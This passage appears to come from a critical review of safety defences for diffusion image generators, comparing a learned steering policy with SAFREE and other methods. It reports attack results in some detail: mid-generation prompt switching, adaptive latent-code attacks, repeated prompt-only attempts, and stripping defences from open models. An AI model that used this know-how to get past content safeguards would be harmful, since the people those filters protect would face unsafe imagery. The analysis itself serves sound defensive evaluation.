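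where $d_t$ is the unsafe direction. Suppose the unwanted concept is cats. The generator predicts the noise for the user's prompt, for an empty prompt and for a prompt that names cats. Comparing the first and last with the empty prompt shows which way each pushes every number in the prediction. Where both push the same way, $d_t$ is the smaller push, and elsewhere it is zero. If the user's prompt pushes a number up by 0.2 and the cat prompt by 0.3, $d_t$ is 0.2, and a strength of 0.5 subtracts 0.3. With the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the user's prompt contributes 1.5, so the correction weakens its push without reversing it.

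### What the policy is rewarded for

At each check, the policy earns

$$r_t = \lambda_t\,(\hat s_{t+5} - \hat s_t) - \text{penalties}$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a weight and the penalties discourage strong corrections and large departures from the original image. The difference may look backwards, but the step number counts down from 50 to 0, so $\hat s_{t+5}$ is the earlier score. If the risk falls from 0.7 at step 30 to 0.4 at step 25, the difference is +0.3. At the end, the policy also earns a reward for an attractive image that matches the prompt, minus a penalty for any remaining unsafe content.

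The weight rises from 0.1 to 1 over the process because the risk score is more reliable near the end. This rewards the policy for delaying its corrections. Suppose the risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 early on. A policy that lets it rise and then brings it back to 0.2 at the end receives a reward of about −0.06 + 0.6 = 0.54 before penalties, while one that holds it at 0.2 throughout receives none. Training with equal weights would show whether the policy learned to delay.

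Without the rewards at each check, the share of unsafe images from risky prompts rose from 19% to 31%. Removing the reward at the end raised it only to 22%, but worsened the FID score from 15.76 to 18.43. Memory added little, since the unsafe share also rose only to 22% without it.

To test whether the strength needed to be learned, Han and Lee fixed it at 0.5. The highest risk score in each batch of 25 images rose from an average of 0.68 to 0.76, and image quality fell. But they report only one fixed value, and a different one might have done better.

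### Results on prompts and during generation

The table shows the share of images that the two checkers classed as unsafe. SAFREE is a rival defence that needs no training. The attacked prompts came from SneakyPrompt and three other existing attacks.

| Model | Prompts | No defence | SAFREE | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Risky | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Attacked | 49% | 20% | 17% |
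| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Risky | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Attacked | 47% | 22% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Risky | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Attacked | 52% | 23% | 19% |

The policy more than halved the share of unsafe images in four of the six rows and nearly halved it in the other two, but so did SAFREE. The results by category average about 19% for risky prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20% on 3.0, so the policy's lead there may be slightly larger than the table suggests. The paper reports that the lead over SAFREE is statistically significant, but the test appears to use the probe's risk score, which the policy was trained to lower. A better check used Q16, a detector not used in training, and found that the policy led SAFREE by 3 to 5 percentage points in five of the six rows and tied in the other.

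The policy has a clearer advantage when, partway through generation, the attacker switches from a harmless prompt to a forbidden one and alters the latent code.

| Defence | No attack | Early switch | Middle switch | Late switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 62% | 68% | 63% |
| UCE | 23% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
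| Learned policy | 19% | 28% | 33% | 48% |

The policy does worst after a late switch, when only two or three checks remain. The appendix gives 68% instead of 60% for an early switch with no defence, which would increase the policy's advantage for early switches.

Han and Lee then adapted the attack to their defence. According to Q16, the ordinary attack on the latent code produced unsafe images 28% of the time. The rate rose to 31% when the attack also tried to fool the probe, and to 35% when it took the whole system into account, including the policy's responses. This is a stronger test than SafeRedir's because the attacker anticipates the corrections. However, the paper doesn't break these rates down by timing. A late switch reached 48% without any knowledge of the defence, so an adaptive late attack could do considerably better than 35%.

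These adaptive attackers all used gradients and controlled the latent code. A more typical attacker is a customer who can only send prompts, but no test trained one against the policy. Such an attacker might learn the task fairly easily, because the system never refuses to return an image. If each attempt had a 17% chance of success, as with the attacked prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 77% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success.

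The defence makes ordinary images somewhat worse. The FID score rose from 14.43 to 15.76 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 13.97 to 16.31 on 3.0. Generating an image on 1.5 took 2.05 seconds with a check every five steps and 4.35 seconds with a check at every step. The tables give no time for the undefended model, so it is unclear how much time the defence adds.

On Stable Diffusion 3.0, checking every three steps seems better than the team's choice of every four. It added 0.27 seconds per image but lowered the share of unsafe images from 23% to 17% and improved the FID score from 16.31 to 14.48.

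### Why open models are different

All of these defences assume that the provider controls the generator. On a hosted service, customers can't edit the parameters or switch off a policy, so a defence that resists attacks through prompts and uploaded pictures can be useful even if it would fail against someone with a copy of the model.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer, however, can leave out SafeRedir and Han and Lee's policy, because both are separate programs attached to an unchanged generator. Most attackers who can overwrite the latent code can do the same.

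A user can't leave out erasure this way, but can fine-tune the model on pictures of the erased concept. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, tried to slow this down. They added random noise to the parameters during erasure and trained the model to do badly on the unwanted content. They then fine-tuned the erased models on sexual content and measured the delay in relearning it, with a higher score for a longer delay.

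The changes had the opposite effect on Stable Diffusion. The delay fell from 538 to 517 for ESD and from 530 to 507 for SalUn, another erasure method, even though both models produced less nudity when prompted before the fine-tuning. With noise alone, ESD's nudity score fell from 0.413 to 0.224, but it still relearned slightly faster than ordinary ESD.

If the original model was ever public, a user doesn't need to restore an erased concept. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which most of these erasure studies modify, is still available to download with every concept intact.
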